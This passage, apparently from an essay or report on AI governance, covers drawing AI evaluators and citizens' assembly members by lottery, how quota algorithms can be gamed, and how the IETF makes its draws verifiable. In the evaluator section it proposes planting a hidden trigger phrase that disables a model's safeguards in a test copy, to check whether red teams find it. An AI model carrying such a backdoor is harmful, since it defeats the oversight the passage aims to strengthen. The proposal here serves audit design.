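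A linear program tends to push each probability to the cap or to zero, which makes assignments more predictable than they need to be. A later paper, *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), looks for ways to spread the probabilities out. It cites a 2023 test by Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, who used the randomness in real conference assignments to estimate how other assignments would have turned out. They found that randomising had reduced review quality only slightly.

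### Eight evaluators and five AI companies

No AI company is publicly known to have let an outside authority draw its evaluator by lot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a mature profession of independent AI auditors, recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. These rules are useful, but an auditor who owns no shares may still have a financial interest in being hired again by the company.

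The peer-review method would suit this field well, because AI evaluators also differ in what they can do. Imagine eight qualified teams and five companies, A to E. A public authority scores each team's fit with each company out of ten:

| Team | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | – | – | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | – | 6 | – | 7 |
| 3 | – | 9 | 7 | 6 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | – | – | 6 |
| 5 | – | 7 | 9 | 8 | – |
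| 6 | 7 | – | 8 | – | 8 |
| 7 | – | 6 | – | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | – | 7 | – | 9 |

Company D does classified work for the government, and only teams 3, 5 and 7 have the required security clearance. For the other companies, a dash means the team has a conflict of interest or lacks an essential skill.

If the authority sent each company its best match, the total fit would be 45, but company A would know that it only had to win over team 1. Capping the probability of every pairing at one half reduces the best expected total to 42.5, a loss of about 6 percent. A cap of one third reduces it to 39.7, a loss of about 12 percent. A cap of one quarter is impossible because every company would need at least four eligible teams, and company D has three.

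With the cap at one third, the authority can run the whole lottery with one roll of a die, giving two faces to each of these plans:

| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | Total fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Team 6 | Team 5 | Team 8 | Team 3 | Team 2 | 34 |
| Second | Team 1 | Team 3 | Team 5 | Team 7 | Team 6 | 44 |
| Third | Team 2 | Team 4 | Team 6 | Team 5 | Team 8 | 41 |

Every company now has three possible evaluators and would have to win over all three to be sure of a friendly one. However, a third of the time the companies get the first plan, in which no team's fit is rated above seven out of ten. The authority should announce all five results together, because anyone who learns one of them can work out the rest.

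Clearance would be the tightest constraint in practice. In the second plan, all three cleared teams are busy, and the idle teams couldn't check the work at company D because they lack clearance. The government also decides who gets clearance, which gives it some of the power that the scrutiny had in Florence. If it wanted company D to be checked leniently, it could refuse clearance to a strict team without giving reasons. Clearing two or three more teams in advance would help with both problems and allow a lower cap.

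A company could also use conflict-of-interest rules to get rid of a team it feared, by offering the team a small contract and then pointing out the conflict. Teams on the list should therefore take no other paid work from any of the five companies, which would also close the gap that the SEC's staff saw in the rating plan. The authority should hear objections only before the draw and only on published grounds, because a company that could object afterwards could keep doing so until it got the team it wanted.

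The companies would pay a fixed levy into a central fund, which would pay the teams. The levy has to be large enough to cover thorough work. Otherwise, the authority would recreate the Gujarati market, in which auditors' fees were too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements.

Access is harder to equalise than money. A company could give one team desks and laptops, as Anthropic did with METR, while making another wait a month for passwords. All five companies should agree to the same terms of access and publication with all eight teams before the first draw. Even then, a new team needs time to learn how a company works. Vannutelli's Italian evidence suggests that this inexperience matters, since the paper's current abstract reports larger gains where the auditors had more expertise. A two-year assignment would give a team time to learn, but it would also give the company longer to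 befriend the team.

Assigning a team to a company for a fixed period, instead of drawing one for each model, would also prevent the timing tricks of the bankruptcy lawyers. Delaying a release by a week, or calling a new model an update, would not change who examined it. Each team would work inside only one company at a time, as the companies reportedly wanted during the 2026 negotiations. They would still worry about a team that knew their secrets moving to a rival. The authority could make teams wait before moving to a direct competitor, but with only eight teams, every such rule makes the next draw more predictable.

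Rare skills can make random assignment meaningless, as in a court division with only one judge. If only one team can test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, requiring the lead team to have this skill gives that team the job every time. It would be better to draw a lead team with broad competence and let it bring in specialists for particular questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that recent employees of AI companies could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive. The authority could keep a separate list of such people and draw from that as well, if it has more than one name.

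Teams will sometimes refuse an assignment. In Italy, about a fifth of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, mostly because the town was far away, and refusals were unrelated to the town's finances. An AI company has more to gain than a town from getting a team it dislikes to refuse, and could pay the team to do so. The authority should draw the replacements and their order at the same time as the original team, and publish the reasons for every refusal.

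The three idle teams could do the back-checks. As in Gujarat, they would repeat a random fifth of the lead team's tests, and the authority would choose which team checks which company only after the lead team had filed its report. If a lead team falsified ten results, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of them would be rechecked. Some AI test results vary between runs, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, but a pattern of errors in the company's favour would be hard to explain.

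Repeating tests is a weaker check on red teams, whose job is to attack a system and find weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for. A lazy or friendly red team can stop looking early without falsifying anything, and a rerun of the attacks it tried will confirm that they failed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical answer by the economist David Rahman, in which the supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI authority could have a team with no current assignment plant a flaw in a test copy of the model, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its safeguards, and see whether the red team finds it. The company would have to hand over the copy without learning what the flaw was, because it could otherwise tip off the red team.

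Five companies are far too few to repeat the Gujarat experiment, but the authority could still use part of its method by phasing in the lottery. Some teams would then work for one company that had hired them and later for another that had drawn them by lot. If the back-checks found more errors in the company's favour in the reports teams wrote when hired than in those the same teams wrote when drawn, the authority would have some evidence about AI evaluators themselves, which nobody has at present.

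## Drawing a citizens' assembly from volunteers

Unlike a lottery among a handful of AI evaluators, selection for a citizens' assembly starts with millions of eligible people, few of whom have ever met anyone from an AI company. But most people who are invited decline or don't respond, so the final lottery draws only from the small and rather unusual minority who accept.

### Who answers the letter

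Organisers usually select an assembly in two stages. They first send invitations to random households, and the people who accept become the pool. These volunteers give their age, sex, home area, education and sometimes their opinions. A computer program then draws the panel from the pool, subject to quotas that keep the panel's make-up close to the population's.

Typically 2 to 5 percent of people invited accept. Climate Assembly UK had a slightly higher acceptance rate in 2019, when about 30,000 letters brought in roughly 1,700 volunteers for 110 seats. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, examined eight real pools, which had four to sixteen volunteers per seat.

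Random invitations make it hard for an organised group to flood the pool. Suppose 1 percent of adults belong to a campaign and the assembly's organiser invites 10,000 people at random. About 100 campaign members will get an invitation. If half of them accept, compared with 3 percent of everyone else, they make up 14 percent of the pool. Even if all 100 accepted, they would make up only 25 percent. An open call, like the one for the expert pool earlier, doesn't limit how many members can volunteer.

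The ceiling disappears if people can pass their invitations on, so organisers need to tie each letter to an address and check that the volunteer lives there. They also need a fair way to choose the addresses. In countries such as Germany, municipalities hold the contact details, and organisers can work with only a limited number of municipalities. An official who picked them by hand might include the city where an AI company is the largest employer. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues study how to choose the cities so that everyone in the country still has an equal chance of an invitation.

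### What a lie is worth

A plain lottery among the volunteers would reproduce whatever is unusual about them. Even if the volunteers were typical, a lottery could leave out a whole group by bad luck. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) repeats this old objection. Quotas solve both problems, but they make some answers on the form more likely to get a volunteer selected than others.

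Suppose a pool of 100 volunteers for a ten-seat panel includes only ten people without a university degree, although half the population has none. The quota reserves five seats for them, so each has a 50 percent chance of selection. The 90 graduates compete for the other five seats, so each has about a 6 percent chance. A graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of eleven people competing for the five reserved seats, which raises their chance to about 45 percent. If that person is selected, people without degrees have four seats instead of five.

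Flanigan and colleagues give a similar example, with proportions based on a real assembly. Only four of 100 volunteers for a panel on climate policy are relatively unconcerned about climate change, but two of the panel's ten seats must go to people with that view. A concerned volunteer who pretends to be unconcerned raises their chance of selection from 8 percent to 40 percent. Volunteers could easily guess that few unconcerned people would sign up, and the organizers can't check anyone's opinion. No selection algorithm removes the problem completely, because correcting a skewed pool means giving some groups better odds than others.

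People who lie as a group can gain more than one person lying alone. Suppose twenty of the 90 graduates are loyal to a company. If they fill in the form honestly, they would win 1.1 seats on average, and they would win five, half the panel, in about one of every 2,800 draws. If all twenty claim to have no degree, they would win 3.3 seats on average, and they would take all five seats reserved for people without degrees in 11 percent of draws.

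This kind of organised lying seems to be rare so far. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) reports anecdotes from practitioners that people who misreport usually act alone, either to improve their own chances or to take a seat that belongs to another group. They tend to claim a more marginalised identity that is hard to verify or challenge. Baharav and Flanigan add that this could change if assemblies become more politically important. An assembly that could delay the release of an AI model would be a more tempting target than most.

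A larger pool makes a single lie less valuable. With 1,000 volunteers in the same proportions, the lying graduate's chance rises from about 0.6 percent to 5 percent, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 40. Twenty loyalists who all lie can expect 0.8 seats instead of 3.3. But if the number of loyalists grows with the pool, to 200, they can again expect 3.3 seats. Sending more invitations therefore protects an assembly much better against a few cheats than against a movement that makes up a fixed share of those who accept.

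### How the program draws the panel

With a single quota category, the choice of algorithm does not affect anyone's chance of being selected, as long as the algorithm treats people in the same group alike. Real assemblies have several overlapping categories, so the choice can change people's chances a lot.

Older programs filled one seat at a time. At each step they drew a random member of the group whose quota was hardest to fill, starting again if the quotas could no longer be met. This produced panels that met the quotas, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. Baharav and Flanigan ran one of these programs, Legacy, on nine real pools. In eight of them, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most 3 percent of the chance that the best available method could have guaranteed every volunteer.

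In 2021 the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and four co-authors proposed a replacement in the journal *Nature*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens assemblies*, panels should represent the population and volunteers should have equal chances of selection, but these aims conflict because some groups volunteer more than others. Their best-known algorithm, Leximin, which many organisers now use, finds a lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

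Leximin doesn't limit how high anyone's chance of selection can get, and a volunteer can exploit this by lying. Suppose the ten-seat panel must also have five members from the city and five from the countryside. All ten people without degrees live in the city, as do 80 of the 90 graduates. The only panels that satisfy both quotas consist of five city people without degrees and five rural graduates. The 80 city graduates cannot be selected, because including any of them would require including a rural person without a degree, and the pool has none.

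One of the 80 now claims to be that person. Valid panels can include the liar together with one of the other 79 city graduates. These 79 have the lowest chances of selection in the pool, and the only way to raise their chances is to put the liar on the panel more often, so leximin puts the liar on every panel. Flanigan and colleagues use a similar pool to prove that a single liar can go from no chance of selection to certain selection however large the pool is, and that a coalition can take almost half the seats.

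The same paper tests methods that penalise high chances of selection. The most resistant method keeps the highest chance as low as possible, and Baharav and Flanigan call a nearly identical version Minimax. It often leaves some volunteers with no chance of selection, which is the reverse of Leximin's weakness.

Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks. If there are $k$ seats and $n$ volunteers, equal treatment would give everyone a chance of $k/n$. Goldilocks chooses the lottery with the smallest value of

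$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{k/n} + \frac{k/n}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

The first term grows when somebody's chance is far above average, and the second grows when somebody's is far below it.

*Maximally Random Sortition* instead makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This "maximum-entropy" lottery is the most unpredictable one the quotas allow. An organiser could run it by drawing ten names from a hat and, if the panel didn't meet the quotas, putting the names back and drawing again. That would take far too long with real quotas, so the program uses shortcuts that give the same odds.

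The table applies all four methods to the example with two quotas. The larger pool has 800 city graduates, 100 city people without degrees and 100 rural graduates. As before, one city graduate lies.

| Method | Liar's chance, 100 volunteers | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Chance of each honest city graduate, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 1 in 800 |
| Maximum entropy | 98% | 68% | 1 in 1,200 |
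| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Minimax | 45% | 5% | 1 in 16,000 |

Every step down the table makes the lie less useful and leaves the honest city graduates worse off. The result for maximum entropy is a little surprising, because *Maximally Random Sortition* proves that, under certain conditions, as the pool grows, the gain from lying under this method shrinks as fast as it can under any method. But the proof is about how fast the gain shrinks, and here the gain starts very high. In the pool of 100, about 3.5 million valid panels include the liar and only about 64,000 don't.

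An organiser would probably notice that 80 percent of the volunteers had no chance of being selected, and relax a quota. But adding just one quota raised the liar's chance from 45 percent to between 89 and 100 percent under three of the four methods.

### Tests on real pools

Flanigan and colleagues tested lies on their eight pools, which came from assemblies with 20 to 110 seats. In one test, a volunteer could lie about only one characteristic but knew which lie would help most. In another, the volunteer claimed whatever was most underrepresented in every category, which takes little more than a guess about who tends to volunteer. Both strategies worked very well against Leximin in most pools, though the second backfired for nearly everyone in two of the eight.

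The researchers simulated larger pools by copying the existing volunteers, sometimes about ten times or more. As the pools grew, gains from lying fell quickly under the methods that penalise high chances of selection, but not under Leximin. Baharav and Flanigan likewise found that doubling the pool did not reduce the gain under a simplified version of Leximin, while Goldilocks did much better.

However, enlarging the pool by copying volunteers may make Leximin look more vulnerable to lying than it would be with a real pool of that size. The most effective lies involve claiming a combination of characteristics that nobody in the pool has, and copying people adds no new combinations. Mailing twice as many households would add some. In one of the pools, 239 volunteers had 202 different combinations between them, so there must have been many plausible ones that nobody had.

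Goldilocks's resistance to manipulation required surprisingly little compromise. In seven of Baharav and Flanigan's nine pools, the lowest and highest chances of selection it gave any volunteer were each within 10 percent of the best any method could achieve for that measure alone. Leximin's highest chance was up to 3.5 times the lowest achievable maximum, and Minimax gave at least one volunteer no chance in eight of the nine pools. In four pools, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer had to be on every possible panel. No algorithm can change that, so an organiser who wants an unpredictable panel has to loosen the quotas or find more volunteers.

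*Maximally Random Sortition* tested its method on a larger collection of 86 pools, and the method could draw a panel from 78 of them within twenty minutes. Making all panels equally likely leaves some volunteers with little chance of being chosen. In a typical pool, the lowest chance was 0.8 percent, compared with about 5 percent under Leximin or Goldilocks and 0.1 percent under Legacy.

The maximum-entropy method has a different advantage, which concerns who sits together. Leximin and Goldilocks usually choose among a fairly small number of panels, and many different lists of panels can give volunteers the same individual chances. Suppose twelve people are competing for three seats. A lottery among four fixed panels of three gives each person a 25 percent chance, but if three allies share one of those panels, they get every seat a quarter of the time. In a draw from all 220 possible panels,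 the chance of that would be 1 in 220. If the program had put the allies on different panels, they would never serve together. Their chance of doing so therefore depends on how the program grouped the volunteers, which hardly anyone would think to check and a dishonest organiser could exploit.

An organiser can combine equal chances of selection with an unpredictable mix of members. A second version of the method takes each volunteer's chance from Leximin or Goldilocks and finds the most random lottery that matches those chances. It is much slower and handled only 48 of the 86 pools with Leximin's chances. Lying would also help a volunteer as much as it does under whichever method supplied the chances, since the liar's chance of selection would be the same.

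For AI oversight, Goldilocks looks like the best default, because it limits how much a volunteer can gain by lying and doesn't shut out honest ones. The second maximum-entropy version would improve on it where a computer can finish the calculation.

### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or don't turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, people with insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. A panel that met every quota when drawn can therefore be skewed again by the time it meets.

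To prepare for dropouts, some organisers draw an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others draw extra members from groups in which they expect people to leave. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, their method kept panels more representative with fewer alternates.

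The method assumes that members drop out independently. That is reasonable for illness or a childcare problem, but not if a company pays people to stay at home or a campaign tells its supporters to walk out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* allows for withdrawals that happen together and for wrong estimates. It plans for the worst pattern of withdrawals within limits the organiser sets, but its experiments used independent withdrawals because the full version was impractical to run.

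The paper also adapts the earlier method to choose a whole panel. In all six Australian pools studied, the adapted method was certain to pick some volunteers and certain to reject others. The paper's own algorithm lets the organiser cap everyone's chances, but making the chances nearly equal increased the worst miss on a quota by 30 to 80 percent of that quota's maximum, compared with using no caps. For a group with at most ten seats, that is three to eight seats further from the target.

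A panel is easier to bribe when its replacements are predictable. Suppose a company has eleven supporters on a panel of 25 and needs thirteen votes. If it knows that the next two alternates also support it, it only has to pay two opponents to stay at home. This is easier than buying two votes, because the absent members don't have to break a promise in front of their colleagues and can plausibly say they are ill. If a lottery picks the replacements and a fifth of the alternates support the company, the same two absences give it a majority about 4 percent of the time.

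As with replacement evaluators, the organiser should draw the order of the alternates along with the panel, but keep it sealed until somebody leaves. If quotas require a replacement with particular characteristics, each group needs several alternates, because sealing the order doesn't hide who comes next when only one person qualifies. The rules should also set the votes needed to win as a share of all members, not just those present. Otherwise, the company could win without any replacements by getting four opponents to stay away, leaving ten against its eleven friends.

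### An AI assembly and its volunteers

An assembly on AI would attract people who care about AI already. Suppose an organiser sends out 20,000 invitations for a 40-seat panel, with these results (the figures are invented):

| Group | Invited | Share who accept | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Activists on AI | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Enthusiasts | 1,600 | 10% | 160 |
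| Everyone else | 18,000 | 2% | 360 |

The first three groups make up 10 percent of the people invited but 44 percent of the volunteers, and a plain lottery would give them between 17 and 18 of the 40 seats on average. Many of the activists would want to stop what the employees are building, so the three groups are not a single faction. But employees and enthusiasts might well agree on many questions, and together they would get between 12 and 13 seats on average. Quotas for age, sex and region would do little to correct this overrepresentation.

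The obvious remedy is a quota for interest in AI, with 36 seats for people who rarely think about the subject and four for the rest. This works if everyone is honest. Each of the 360 uninterested volunteers then has a 10 percent chance of a seat and each of the other 280 has a 1.4 percent chance, so an enthusiast can multiply their chances by about seven by claiming to be uninterested. If half of the enthusiasts do so, the 280 get about fourteen seats, ten of them held by people who lied. That is still fewer than they would get without the quota, which would increase their share only if more than about three quarters of them lied. But ten members who hide their interest may do more harm than ten whose interest is known.

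Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping quotas on characteristics that strongly affect who volunteers. This removes the reason to lie, but here it would also remove the only quota that deals with the main problem. It makes more sense to drop quotas that matter less to a debate about AI, because every extra category creates more missing combinations for a liar to claim.

Several other measures need no new mathematics. The easiest is to verify what volunteers say about themselves. The organiser has to check only the 40 people drawn and their alternates, not all 640 volunteers, and can replace anyone who lied. Age, address and current employer are fairly easy to check. The lack of a degree is harder, because no document proves that someone never went to university, and an interest in AI is harder still. The organiser could also ask volunteers to sign a statement about their employment, shareholdings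 and membership of campaign groups, with a penalty for lying. Excluding current employees of AI companies would be sensible, but in this example it would remove only 40 of the 280.

The organiser could also ask people about their interest in AI before telling them the assembly's topic. The invitation could describe an assembly on "an important question of national policy" and ask for views on ten subjects, one of them AI. Volunteers wouldn't know which answer to fake, and AI enthusiasts would have no special reason to accept. But uninterested people may leave when they learn the topic. If a third of the 36 uninterested members left and nobody replaced them, the other four members would make up 14 percent of the panel instead of 10. The organiser would therefore need plenty of alternates from the uninterested group.

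Doubling the mailing to 40,000 letters would halve each volunteer's chance of a seat, and with it the gain from a lie, but the three groups would still make up 44 percent of the pool. Raising the acceptance rate among everyone else from 2 percent to 6 percent would reduce that share to 21 percent, and the three groups could then expect about eight seats without any quota for interest in AI.

Payment is the most promising way to recruit people with little interest in AI, along with childcare, travel costs and a legal right to time off work. Most assemblies already pay their members something. A higher fee may persuade somebody with no interest in AI and a weekend job to take part. It might also attract a few more enthusiasts, but many of them would have come anyway. Organisers could measure the effect by randomly varying the fee offered in invitation letters and comparing who accepts.

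## Making the draw verifiable

An organiser with a good pool and sensible quotas can still rig the draw, and the result won't show it. A fair lottery is equally likely to produce any of the about 1.2 quadrillion possible groups of nine from a pool of two hundred, so no list of nine names proves fraud. An official could run the lottery on a private computer, repeat it until the forty loyalists have a majority, and announce the last run as if it were the first. About forty runs give an even chance of success, and they take less than a second.

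Officials can recount the ballots in a disputed election, but they can't check a lottery by repeating it, because a second honest draw would usually give a different result. Mowbray and Gollmann count this among the drawbacks of elections that involve chance, because mistakes in carrying them out may be harder to detect.

### The boy who drew the lots

The traditional safeguard is to hold the draw in front of witnesses. Athens used its allotment machines in public, and Florentine office holders watched the notary draw names, although watching was little help once officials had tampered with the bags. Witnesses also can't tell whether the person drawing is feeling for a particular ball.

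According to Mowbray and Gollmann, Venice originally appointed a noble to draw the lots when it elected a doge. In 1328 it gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*, presumably because people had noticed the noble might not draw fairly. (The chronicle of the 1268 election already mentions a boy drawing lots, so the change may have been smaller.) On election day, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed in St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*.

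Everyone knew where and roughly when the boy would be picked, so a faction could train a boy to favour it and release him at the right moment. Mowbray and Gollmann think this was probably the easiest way to attack the whole ten-round procedure. They suggest choosing the place at the last minute, by a method that relied on more than one noble, and letting nobles object to a boy who seemed biased. The objections would have needed a limit, or a faction could have kept objecting until its own boy turned up.

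### A draw that anyone can repeat

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) started out much as Venice did. Each year it draws ten volunteers for a nominating committee, which chooses candidates for many of the organisation's leading posts and can't choose its own members. For the first three committees, a member of the clergy picked names out of a container, and for the fourth the chair's spouse did. An algorithm has made the selection since 1997. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes the method that the IETF still uses:

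1. The chair publishes a numbered list of the eligible volunteers, allows time for disputes about it, and then freezes it.
2. Before the draw, the chair publishes the exact algorithm and names the future events that will supply its random numbers, such as particular draws of government lotteries.
3. Once those lotteries have taken place, the chair runs the algorithm on the winning numbers and publishes both the numbers and the result.
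4. Anyone can repeat the calculation and complain before a fixed deadline.

The algorithm sorts each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest, because different outlets may report them in different orders. It joins them into one line of text, adds a counter, and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a long, random-looking number. Changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. With 25 volunteers, the algorithm divides the hash by 25, and the remainder plus one is the winner's place on the list. In Eastlake's worked example, the first remainder is 16, so the seventeenth person wins. The algorithm then removes that person, raises the counter by one, and divides the new hash by 24.

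*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets out the current rules. Outsiders must be able to verify that the selection method is fair, meaning that every eligible volunteer is equally likely to be selected, and unbiased, meaning that nobody can steer it towards a particular outcome. A program on an official's private computer might meet both conditions, but nobody else could confirm that it did. The rules also give the community at least a week to challenge the result.

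One lottery doesn't provide quite enough randomness. The US Powerball has about 292 million possible results, so it could produce at most one in four million of the possible nine-member panels. Eastlake recommends three or four sources and calls ten too many, because each extra one might be late, cancelled or ambiguous. In the IETF's 2014 draw, a US Treasury figure it needed came out late. The IETF (2014) also admitted in its report that it had announced a EuroMillions draw for Friday, July 5, when the Friday was July 4. The intended date was clear because EuroMillions doesn't hold draws on Saturdays. If both dates had been plausible, the chair could have chosen whichever result they preferred.

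### Four ways to cheat that remain

Deleting one name from the list changes the number the algorithm divides by, which can change every selection. An official who can calculate the result and then alter the list under the guise of correcting it effectively gets a second draw. Eastlake's rule is to leave doubtful names on the list, never renumber it, and skip anyone drawn who turns out to be ineligible. Late complaints from people who were left off should fail automatically.

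Refusing to reopen a list once the numbers are known can be hard on individuals. Salz (2022), that year's chair, found that a gap in the registration system had kept about seven qualified people off a list of 265. Each of them lost a roughly 4 percent chance of being selected. That seems a smaller harm than letting officials change the list when they already know the numbers.

If any random numbers are published before the deadline for disputing the list, someone missing from it could wait to see them before deciding whether to complain. Overeinder warned that a valid complaint at that stage would mean choosing new random numbers (*NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers*, 2025). After feedback from the community, the chair moved every source of random numbers to a date after the deadline (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025).

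**Repeating the draw.** The IETF's best-known dispute of this kind came in 2006. The chair, Andrew Lange, had published the list late, with an ineligible member of another IETF board on it. Although the draw didn't select that person, Lange removed the name and ordered a second draw with new stock-market figures (announcement forwarded by Farber, 2006, in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*). By then the people selected in the first draw were already preparing to serve.

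Carpenter (2006) had privately advised Lange that only a reset could make certain the selection was unbiased. Henrik (2006), in *Re*, an email to the IETF's discussion list, replied that resets would let a chair plant an ineligible name and then cancel any result he disliked, though he stressed that he suspected no foul play. Another email to the list, the IETF's *Re* (2006), suggests a sensible test, which is that a second draw is unbiased if the decision to hold it is made before anyone has seen the first result. Lange's reset failed that test, however good his intentions. A faction with 40 percent of a large pool has a 27 percent chance of winning a majority on a nine-member panel, and one optional redraw raises that chance to 46 percent.

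Organizers can guard against manipulation by announcing a single draw on a set date and treating its result as final. The published rules should already name a replacement in case a source of randomness fails.

**Influencing a source of randomness.** Eastlake excludes any source that a reasonable person might think the organisers could influence. An AI authority must also exclude anything the companies could influence, such as the trading volume of their shares, which a company could change by placing one more order. Suppose a company knew all the other random numbers and could choose the last one from a hundred values. It could run the algorithm on each value, with an 82 percent chance that at least one would give the forty loyalists their majority. For this reason, Eastlake wants the last source to be especially strong, such as a government lottery. Anyone able to rig a lottery would almost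 certainly do so for the prize money.

**Disqualifying people after the draw.** The IETF allows at most two committee members per employer, so the chair skips a third person from the same company and moves to the next name. In 2020 the tenth person drawn was the third from Cisco, and the IETF's *Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020) names him and gives the reason. The IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019) shows that in 2019 the chair had to restore an Ericsson volunteer to sixth place in the order, which put a later Ericsson volunteer over the cap. Anyone could check both decisions because the rule is simple and the order was public.

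Even a simple cap on members per employer requires care in deciding which companies count as one employer. *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (Mishra, 2026) lists two members from differently named Huawei companies. A chair who treated every subsidiary as a separate employer could have admitted several more from Huawei. The IETF also lets members stay if they change jobs during their term, even when this puts three people from one company on the committee. An AI authority should probably be stricter, because an AI company could otherwise get around the cap by hiring members.

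Vague grounds for disqualification are much more dangerous. If an official can remove three people of their choice from the order, the forty loyalists' chance of a majority rises from 1.7 to 6.6 percent. The authority should therefore publish the permitted grounds before the draw and, after it, the reason for every removal.

Voluntary withdrawals are harder to police. In 2022 a selected volunteer stopped answering, and the chair took the next name on the list. According to the IETF's final report on that committee, someone appealed on the grounds that the rules called for a new draw. The appeal failed, and the IETF recorded that the rules were unclear. Taking the next name leaves no room for the chair's judgement, but it makes replacements predictable, which helps a briber.

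Eastlake's (2024) proposed revision of the 2004 document would let the chair hide the order of replacements. The chair starts with a secret number, hashes it, and repeatedly hashes the result to make a chain. The chair publishes the last value before the draw, then reveals earlier values one at a time as replacements are needed. Anyone can check a revealed value by hashing it, but nobody can work backwards from it to the next one. This method still relies on the chair to keep the secret. A simpler solution for an AI authority is to use a new government lottery, named in advance, for each round of replacements.

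### A thousand numbered panels

An assembly with quotas can't use the IETF's algorithm directly, because the algorithm draws people one at a time and could easily miss a quota. Programs such as Leximin and Goldilocks instead assign a probability to each of many possible panels. This may be fair, but a member of the public would see only a list of names from a computer.

Baharav and Flanigan describe a way to finish the selection in public. The organiser rounds the probabilities and makes a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000, in which more probable panels appear more than once. A panel with a probability of 2.04 percent would appear about twenty times. The organiser publishes the list with code numbers in place of names, then draws one panel live, perhaps with three lottery balls for the digits. A volunteer who appears on 65 of the 1,000 panels can count them and see that their chance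 of selection is 6.5 percent.

Rounding makes the chances slightly less equal than those the program computed. For most volunteers the change is trivial, but very small chances can round to zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 volunteers, Goldilocks gave the liar a 28 percent chance and each of the 799 honest city graduates about 1 in 2,800. If the list keeps the liar's chance the same, only 280 of its 1,000 panels have a place for an honest city graduate, so at least 519 of these graduates have no chance. A list of 10,000 panels would need only one more lottery ball and could put each honest city graduate on three or four panels.

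Real pools are rarely so extreme. Baharav and Flanigan cite a 2021 proof by Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia that suitable rounding methods keep the lottery close to the best possible under Leximin. Baharav and Flanigan also ran tests on real pools and found that rounding the Goldilocks lottery worsened the highest and lowest chances of selection little or not at all.

The live draw proves only that the last step was random. A dishonest organiser could still run the program many times and keep a list that seats certain allies together. Preventing this requires somebody independent to rerun the program on the original pool. The organiser can't simply publish the data for this, because a volunteer's combination of age, district and education may identify them. The organiser could also decide after the draw which person was volunteer 57. To prevent this, the organiser can publish a hash of the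 full key of names and numbers before the draw, since any later change to the key would produce a different hash.

### What an auditor should check

An auditor of an AI body's draw doesn't need to be a mathematician, but should start work before the draw takes place:

- Save a copy of the frozen list on the day it appears and compare it with the one that the authority used.
- Confirm that the authority named its algorithm and sources before any of the random numbers existed, and that no company under review could influence them.
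- Collect the lottery results from the lotteries themselves and run the algorithm on a separate computer.
- Ask for records of cancelled draws and find out who had seen the result when the authority cancelled them.
- Compare each removal with the published grounds, and over several years look for removals that mostly favour one side.
- Contact the people who withdrew and ask whether anybody encouraged them to.

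### Publishing the names

The IETF publishes its volunteers' names and affiliations before the draw and the committee's names straight afterwards. This makes the draw easy to check, but it would also tell an AI company whom to approach. The nine members' names are more sensitive than the volunteers', since bribery is much cheaper after the draw than before it.

An AI authority could publish the two hundred names but hide their order. It would shuffle them privately, number them, and publish a hash of the numbered list before the lotteries. Everyone could then see that the draw picked, say, numbers 17, 42 and 108, without knowing who they were. After the panel voted, the authority would release the numbered list, and anyone could check it against the hash and repeat the draw.

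Until then, the public would have to trust an auditor to confirm that the right nine people were serving. The auditor would also have to supervise the employer cap, since outsiders couldn't tell which numbers shared an employer. The secrecy would end if the authority leaked the information or a member told a company about their selection.

These drawbacks are reasonable for a panel that hears a case and votes within a week, although the company will still see the members at the hearing. A board that spends months questioning a company's staff cannot keep its membership secret from that company, so the authority should publish the members' names.

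## Influence on members after the draw

Once a company knows who sits on a board, it can approach the members directly. It may also be able to influence them without approaching them, because most of what they learn about a model comes from people they didn't choose, such as the staff who write their briefings, the experts who testify and the company's own engineers. Suppose a fair briefing gives each of nine honest members a 60 percent chance of recognising an unsafe model. If they judge independently, a majority will recognise it 73 percent of the time. If a slanted briefing lowers each member's chance to 40 percent, that figure falls to 27 percent.

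Critics of sortition argue that a lottery merely moves capture from the choice of members to their information and agenda.

### The case against relying on a lottery

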